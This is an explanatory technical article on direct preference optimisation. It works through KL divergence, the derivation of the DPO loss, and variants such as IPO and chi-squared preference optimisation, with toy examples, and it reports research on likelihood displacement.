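# KL penalties in direct preference optimisation: reward margin, stability and response length

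## What are a preference pair, a reference policy and a KL penalty?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The DPO loss compares the model with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting checkpoint. Many practitioners add a separate penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, because the loss alone may not keep them close.

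Developers still use DPO, though it is no longer central to the field. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training (everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text), Lambert lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models whose training includes DPO or a closely related method. Lambert concludes that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

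### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, and repeating this produces a whole response, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

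$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in turn, the response has probability 0.09. Such products shrink very fast: two hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to about $6\times10^{-61}$. So practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is −0.693 − 1.609 − 0.105 = −2.408. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

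The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. In this literature, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model to raise the log-probability of each token in a set of good demonstrations. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), this stage gives the model the ability to follow instructions, which later stages build on. But SFT only teaches the model to imitate, and its loss has no term for responses the model should avoid. DPO then trains one copy of the SFT checkpoint as the policy and keeps another frozen as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

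### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The usual notation is $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for winning and $l$ for losing. For example, the prompt might be "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response "Canberra" and the rejected one "Sydney".

At first, people did the labelling. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labellers picked the best of four responses because people had struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Even so, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, where random guessing would give 25%. A strong language model now usually does the labelling. Some recipes, including Olmo 3's, rely instead on the difference in ability between the models that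 wrote the responses. Lambert gives the example of a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

Whatever its origin, a preference pair records only which response was preferred, so a slightly better response and a much better one are labelled the same way.

### KL divergence in both directions

To say how far the policy has moved from the reference, one needs a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. KL divergence is the usual choice. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each response, and averages that over responses. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on which distribution supplies the average, so there are two versions. Reverse KL averages over the responses that the policy produces:

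$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Forward KL averages over the responses that the reference produces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a toy model can give only three answers to the earlier question about Australia. The reference policy gets it wrong 60% of the time. After some training, the policy has almost stopped answering "Melbourne" and has moved that probability to "Canberra".

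| Response | Reference | Policy | log(policy / reference) | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.203 | 0.099 | −0.081 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.303 | −0.023 | 0.230 |
| Total | | | | 0.076 | 0.149 |

The fourth column holds the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Reverse KL is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy.

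Forward KL is about twice as large as reverse KL here because of "Melbourne". The policy hardly ever gives that answer, so its large negative log-ratio barely counts in the reverse average, whereas the forward average gives it the reference's weight of 0.10. If the policy never answered "Melbourne" and gave each of the other two cities a probability of 0.5, reverse KL would be only 0.112, but forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL becomes the larger of the two if the policy instead starts giving an answer that the reference almost never gives.

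Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same asymmetry in general terms. Reverse KL is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference puts little, and forward KL is large when the new model puts little probability on responses that are likely under the reference. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL from the demonstration distribution to the model. Because the two directions differ, KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people often call it "KL distance".

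### The reward objective with a KL penalty

The classic form of RLHF has two stages after SFT. Developers first train a reward model on the comparisons, a network $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a score. Then they sample responses from the policy, score them, and update the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective in that second stage is the expected reward minus a penalty on reverse KL:

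$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training adjusts the policy to maximise $J$ averaged over the prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given departure from the reference.

Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for using the penalty. A reward model is trained on a limited range of text, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. The penalty also keeps the policy's output varied. In some tasks their labellers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a more basic reason, which would hold even if the reward model were perfect. Reward alone has a degenerate optimum, in which the policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring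 response. They concede that for translation or summarisation one may want only the best output, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is, and because the single most likely output is often poor.

The toy model shows the trade-off if "Canberra" has a reward of 1, the other two cities have a reward of 0, and $\beta=1$. A policy that stays at the reference has an average reward of 0.4 and no penalty, so its total is 0.4. A policy that always answers "Canberra" gets the full reward of 1, but its reverse KL is $\log(1/0.4)=0.916$, so its total is 0.084, lower than the reference policy's. The highest possible total is 0.523, from a policy that answers "Canberra" 64% of the time.

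That number comes from a formula. For any reward function and any positive $\beta$, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses.

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to 1. In the toy case the products are 0.5 for "Sydney", $0.4e=1.087$ for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Melbourne". They sum to $Z=1.687$, and dividing gives 0.296, 0.644 and 0.059. "Sydney" is still five times as likely as "Melbourne", as it was under the reference, because the two have equal rewards.

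The proof is short. Write the KL term as an average log-ratio, divide the whole objective by $-\beta$, gather the reference and the reward into one quantity $g$, and the problem becomes one of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log g(x,y)\big],
\qquad g(x,y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $g$ would be the target distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by $Z(x)$ fixes this, at the price of a correction term:

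$$=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, so the choice of $\pi$ affects only the KL term. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions match, so the optimal policy is $\pi=\pi^*$.

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the argument is mathematically the same as the proof behind variational inference, a standard statistical method for approximating a posterior. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the optimum a "reward-tilted reference". A large $\beta$ keeps the optimum close to the reference, while a small one concentrates probability on the best-scoring responses. The toy model would answer "Canberra" 42% of the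 time with $\beta=10$ and 99% of the time with $\beta=0.2$. A response with zero probability under the reference has zero probability under the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Lambert also reports that some recent reinforcement-learning recipes, such as those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped this penalty. It is harder to drop from DPO, because DPO's derivation starts from the formula above, which divides by $\beta$.

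### From the reward to the DPO loss

Even with a formula for $\pi^*$, computing it is hard because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ responses. RLHF avoids computing the sum by sampling responses and updating the policy gradually. DPO's loss does not contain the sum.

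This takes one more ingredient, a model of how rewards produce preferences. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard statistical model for contests between two items, and it serves for sports teams as well as for responses. It says that

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w\succ y_l$ means that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.731. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Add 100 to both and the prediction stays the same.

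In ordinary RLHF, developers fit the reward model by maximising this probability over the preference pairs. The derivation of DPO goes the other way and writes the reward in terms of the policy. Take logarithms on both sides of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for $r$. With $\rho^*(x,y)$ standing for the log-ratio of a response when the policy is $\pi^*$, the result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\rho^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

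The troublesome sum is still there, in the last term. Now subtract the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one, as the Bradley–Terry model requires:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\,\rho^*(x,y_w)+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\rho^*(x,y_l)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards include the same term, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. At the toy model's optimum, the log-ratio is 0.477 for "Canberra" and −0.523 for "Sydney". The difference is exactly 1, which equals the original reward gap, and calculating it doesn't require knowing that $\log Z$ is 0.523.

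What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and choose $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

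Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset, and $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio under the trainable policy.

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, which is the reward formula without the term that cancels. This is why the original paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The reward margin, $m$, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on a single pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

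The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code. It uses four log-probabilities per pair, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference. Training requires no sampling and no separate reward model. Since the reference never changes, its two log-probabilities can be computed once for each pair and stored, which cuts peak memory by about half according to Lambert's figures.

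### The first step and the gradient

At the start of training the policy and the reference are the same model. Every response then has a probability ratio of 1 and a log-ratio of 0, so every implicit reward and every margin is 0 as well. The loss on each pair is

$$-\log\sigma(0)=-\log\tfrac12=\log 2\approx 0.693$$

This holds for any dataset, any $\beta$ and any response length. If the first logged loss of a DPO run is far from 0.693, either the set-up contains a mistake or the reference differs from the starting policy.

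From there the gradient determines what happens. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin depends on $\theta$ only through the policy's two log-probabilities, each multiplied by $\beta$; the reference is frozen, so its terms vanish on differentiation. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

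The bracket gives the direction. A step of gradient descent pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the weight of the pair, and it depends on how the implicit rewards currently rank the two responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it behaves like this:

| Reward margin $m$ | Loss on the pair | $\sigma(-m)$ | Weight at $\beta=0.1$ |
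|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

Every pair starts with weight $\beta/2$. If the policy drifts towards the wrong order on a pair, that pair's weight rises towards $\beta$. Once the margin is wide in the correct direction, the pair has almost no further effect. The original paper found that a naive version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

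At $\beta=0.1$, the small margins in the table correspond to large changes in probability. A margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what they were under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.5$, the same margin requires a factor of about 7.

The reference policy appears in this gradient only inside the weight, so it affects the size of each pair's contribution but not its direction. The weight can be very small but is always positive, so the loss on a pair always favours a wider margin unless the data also contain the same two responses in the opposite order.

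## Does the standard DPO loss already keep a model close to its reference?

The standard DPO loss only partly keeps a model close to its reference. It limits how far the policy can shift the odds between the two responses in a pair, but that limit disappears when every label for the pair agrees. Responses outside the dataset do not appear in the loss. In practice, the training recipe, mainly short runs and small learning rates, does much to keep the model near its starting checkpoint.

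### Why people call beta a KL strength

The name "KL penalty" comes from the RLHF objective, where $\beta$ directly weights the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" into the DPO loss through the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more guarded, saying that in practice developers tune $\beta$ as a setting for the stability and strength of alignment.

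When labellers disagree, $\beta$ does limit how far the policy moves from the reference. Suppose many people judge the same two responses and three quarters of them pick the same one. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when the margin is $\log 3\approx1.10$, because $\sigma(1.10)=0.75$. The gap between the two log-ratios therefore settles at $1.10/\beta$. This means the policy multiplies the reference's odds of producing the preferred response over the other by $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 at $\beta=1$, 9 at $\beta=0.5$ and 59,049 at $\beta=0.1$.

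But this calculation involves only the gap between two log-ratios. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that DPO therefore does not explicitly require the chosen response to become more likely than it was under the reference. The policy could divide the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses by a thousand without changing the loss. The only constraint on responses outside the dataset is that all the probabilities must sum to 1.

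### Three policies with the same loss

A hypothetical example shows how much freedom this leaves. A prompt has four possible responses: the chosen one, the rejected one, an ordinary one that the reference usually gives, and an odd one that it gives once in a million tries. Training might produce any of the three policies below.

| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
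| Chosen | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Rejected | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Ordinary | 0.799999 | 0.989899 | 0.494999 | 0.0899 |
| Odd | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.9 |
| DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.693 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 2.67 |

Under policy A, the chosen response is one-tenth as likely as under the reference, a log-ratio of −2.303, and the rejected response is one-thousandth as likely, a log-ratio of −6.908. The gap is 4.605, the margin is 0.461, and the loss is 0.489. Under policy B, the chosen response is five times as likely as under the reference and the rejected response is one-twentieth as likely. The gap is again 4.605, so the margin and loss are also the same. Policy C gives both responses the same probabilities as policy A.

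The three policies would behave very differently in use. Policy B is presumably what the developer wanted. Policy A has nearly stopped giving the chosen response, and policy C gives the odd response nine times out of ten. Almost all of C's reverse KL comes from that response, which contributes $0.9\log 900{,}000\approx12.3$. The weight on the pair in the gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is 0.039 for all three policies, so it does not distinguish them either.

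A fourth policy could reach the same DPO loss as A, B and C while staying closer to the reference. The smallest reverse KL compatible with a gap of 4.605 is about 0.10, and the policy that achieves it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.116, the rejected one 0.001 and the ordinary one 0.883. An explicit KL term would favour this policy over the other three, other things being equal.

DPO was derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but recovering that objective's optimal policy from differences between log-ratios requires comparisons that connect every response the model can give. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses, equally likely under the reference, and data that compare only two of them. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimises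 the loss, whatever probability it gives the third, so there are infinitely many optima. Their example uses a loss of their own, but the same reasoning applies to DPO. They prove that the optimum is unique if the data can include every response that the reference can give. A coverage theorem by Song and colleagues makes a related requirement precise for DPO, and no finite dataset of text comes close to meeting that requirement.

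### When one response always wins

In the earlier example, the difference in reward stayed finite because a quarter of the labellers disagreed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues considered the case where all labellers agree. The Bradley–Terry model then has to predict the preference with probability 1, which requires an infinite difference in reward. Dividing that difference by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero for every value of $\beta$.

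Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous, even though people rarely all agree. If 80% of people would prefer one response, three independent labels all favour it about half the time ($0.8^3=0.512$). A single label is always unanimous, so the DPO loss for a pair with one label has no minimum, and only conflicting pairs, the limits of the network or the end of training can stop the margin from growing.

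Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF partly avoids this problem because its reward model underfits. The ideal rewards would be infinite, but a trained and regularised network gives finite ones, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

They checked the argument on a toy problem with three actions and three comparisons that ranked the actions from best to worst. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always picked the top action at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

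Their reply is identity preference optimisation (IPO). In the objective behind DPO, the quantity to maximise is the log-odds that a response wins a comparison, which goes to infinity as the probability of winning approaches 1. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the KL term always has a bounded opponent. On a dataset this becomes a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

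IPO trains the policy toward a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ between the log-ratios, and the loss rises if the gap exceeds this target. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, which multiplies the reference's odds by about 148. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and one always wins, IPO's optimal policy gives the winner a probability of 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.622 at $\beta=1$ and 0.512 at $\beta=10$. The DPO optimum gives it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

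Because IPO's target is finite, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank a pair the wrong way round. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens when the reference favours the rejected response strongly enough. At $\beta=0.1$, the reference has to make the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

The more serious limitation is that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objected early on that IPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value, but does not keep each probability near its reference value. Policies A, B and C show this, since all three have an IPO loss of 0.156. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which builds one of its methods on IPO, still uses the boundedness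 argument to explain it. The argument is that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can therefore dominate the KL term.

### Why chosen responses can become less likely

In policies A and C, the chosen response lost probability even though the loss improved. In real training too, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall along with the loss, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

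Several groups had already seen the preferred response's probability fall during DPO, and attributed this to limited model capacity or to interference between many training examples and tokens. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They trained each model on a single prompt, which asked it to agree or disagree with a statement, and both responses were one token long. Before DPO, each model had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

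| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
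| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the fall in probability does not reliably indicate the harm. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the probability went to the same word with different capitalisation or spacing. The catastrophic cases came from preference pairs whose two responses had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they used IPO instead of DPO, which is expected because the IPO loss also depends only on the gap.

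They explain the single-token case geometrically. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector matches the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. Whatever "No" and "Never" have in common largely cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction may have little to do with "No". Any token whose vector lies along that direction, sometimes including "Yes", gains probability.

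Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe a more general mechanism, which they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. One small step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where $C=\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. To first order, the change in each log-probability is its own gradient multiplied by that step:

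$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The term $g_w\cdot g_l$ appears in both changes and measures how much a parameter update that raises one response's log-probability also raises the other's. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen response becomes less likely. If it exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$, the rejected response becomes more likely. The margin grows either way, because the difference between the two changes is $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. For instance, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,\,0.5)$, the chosen log-probability falls by $C$ and the rejected one by $2.25C$.

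The shared term tends to be large when the two responses have many tokens in common. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with preference labels. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both ended higher for Mistral 7B and lower for Llama-3 8B, while the margin grew in both models. Yuan and colleagues also observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, and in that case the shared term can pull both probabilities down.

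Displacement matters most when it undoes the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

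To find the pairs responsible, they devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the model's internal state vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=S_w\!\cdot S_l-\|S_w\|^2$$

Higher scores predicted larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores and adding a supervised term on the chosen responses each prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

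Later work has mostly examined where the lost probability goes. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, argue that when a DPO step makes the chosen response less likely, the probability flows mainly to the response that the model already considers most likely. Policy A is an example, with a reverse KL of only 0.19, so a low reverse KL doesn't show that the chosen response has kept its probability. In a small demonstration, they asked a model with half a billion parameters for $11\times12$ and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving out its most likely answer. The correct answers gained probability, but so did the omitted one.

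### Is KL too weak a penalty for a fixed dataset?

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that even a real KL term, used in place of DPO's implied one, is too weak in the offline setting, where the dataset is fixed and nobody labels new responses from the policy.

They start from error in the reward. A reward learned from the reference's responses is accurate, on average, for the kinds of response that the reference gives. If the policy gives some response a thousand times as often as the reference did, an error in that response's reward counts a thousand times as much. The quantity to control is therefore the probability ratio itself, whereas reverse KL depends on its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio:

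$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ is 0.11 for policy A, 0.90 for B and about 405,000 for C. Huang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward differences have a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference's responses, their average error on the policy's responses is at most of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}}$. The KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee.

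The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. With a chi-squared term added, the limit is of the order of $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,026 and 11.

They illustrate this with a small problem. Suppose the reference gives a safe response half the time, a poor one 40% of the time, and two rare ones 5% each. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the poor one 0. One of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner has only the data to tell them apart. Ten pairs sampled from the reference miss both rare responses about 12% of the time, and the learner must then guess which has the reward of 1. If the guess is wrong and $\beta=0.1$, the KL optimum gives the worthless rare response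 94% of the time and the safe one only 6%. Adding the chi-squared term changes these to about 26% and 72%. Under KL, the safe response loses probability even though it is the better of the two in the data, which is also a case of likelihood displacement. A larger $\beta$ would avoid the mistake, but the policy would also learn little when the guess is right.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. It replaces the log-ratio $\log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio, with $z+\log z$, and clips the resulting margin. They prove that the trained policy competes with any alternative that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

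The new loss is 0.485 for policy A, 0.325 for B and 0.485 for C. It favours B, where the chosen response gained probability, but it cannot separate A from C because the odd response is still absent from the data. The theorem rules out policies like C only because its proof assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by a bounded amount. For C, the difference would be about 90,000.

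In a small experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise TL;DR posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. At $\beta=0.05$, χPO and DPO performed similarly after one pass through the data, with win rates of 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After two passes, the win rates were 56.1% for χPO and 50.3% for DPO, and after four they were 48.0% and 38.0%. At $\beta=0.005$, DPO collapsed but χPO did not. Reverse KL during training was also much lower under χPO than under DPO at the same $\beta$.

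Some researchers had proposed adding a term to DPO that raises the log-probability of responses sampled from the reference. This term is a forward KL penalty, up to a constant. Huang and colleagues prove that it does not give the same guarantee for general language models.

### Early stopping and small learning rates

One could object that real runs never get near the troubling optima. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a way to curb overfitting. Typical settings are also cautious. For example, the DPO baseline in *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) used $\beta=0.1$, a single pass through the data, and a learning rate that fell from $5\times10^{-7}$ to zero.

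The loss also helps keep the model close to its reference because a pair has less influence on training as its margin grows. If $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$ stays constant, $m+e^m$ rises linearly with the number of steps, and reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching 5. A run that trains on each pair once will normally stop long before the probability of the rejected response gets close to zero.

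The experimental results partly support this. DPO matched χPO after one pass through the training data, and DPO's win rate had peaked about halfway through that pass. In one of Jian and colleagues' runs, the probability of the chosen response rose at first and fell only later. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in general instruction tuning, since DPO-trained models do well on benchmarks.

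This is a good answer to the argument about infinite margins, but it is weaker against displacement, which can occur without a large margin. Policies A and C, for example, have margins of only 0.461. Small steps help against displacement by limiting movement in every direction, including the one the developer wants. Neither the learning rate nor the number of steps appears in the loss, so two runs with the same $\beta$ can end at very different distances from the reference.

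Conservative training settings also have to be tuned. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports results for 16 DPO configurations on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, varying $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps. One configuration improved the model in airline, retail and banking tasks. Another overfitted, and its banking score fell to 0.01. A third lost much of the model's existing ability in airline and retail tasks. The paper's diagnosis is that the margin can be high while the implicit reward for the chosen response is negative, which means that correct responses have become less likely than they were under the reference.

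## How is a separate KL penalty added to DPO?

To penalise divergence explicitly, developers attach one more term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\hat D(\theta)$$

Here $\hat D$ is an estimate of a divergence between the policy and the frozen reference, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The coefficient $\beta$ stays inside the DPO loss and acts only on the two responses in a pair, while $\lambda$ applies to whatever text is used to compute $\hat D$.

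Policies A, B and C all had a DPO loss of 0.489. If $\hat D$ is the exact reverse KL and $\lambda=0.01$, their total losses become 0.491, 0.495 and 0.610. The penalty raises the loss most for C, which gives the odd response nine times out of ten.

The exact KL divergence is impractical to compute for a real model because it is a sum over every possible response. A practical penalty requires choosing the direction of the divergence, the source of the text used to estimate it, how much of the vocabulary to compare at each position, and whether to sum or average over positions.

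### Direction and source of text

The direction of the KL penalty matters even between A and B. Reverse KL penalises A less than B, although A has nearly stopped giving the chosen response, while forward KL penalises B less. But reverse KL penalises C far more than forward KL does.

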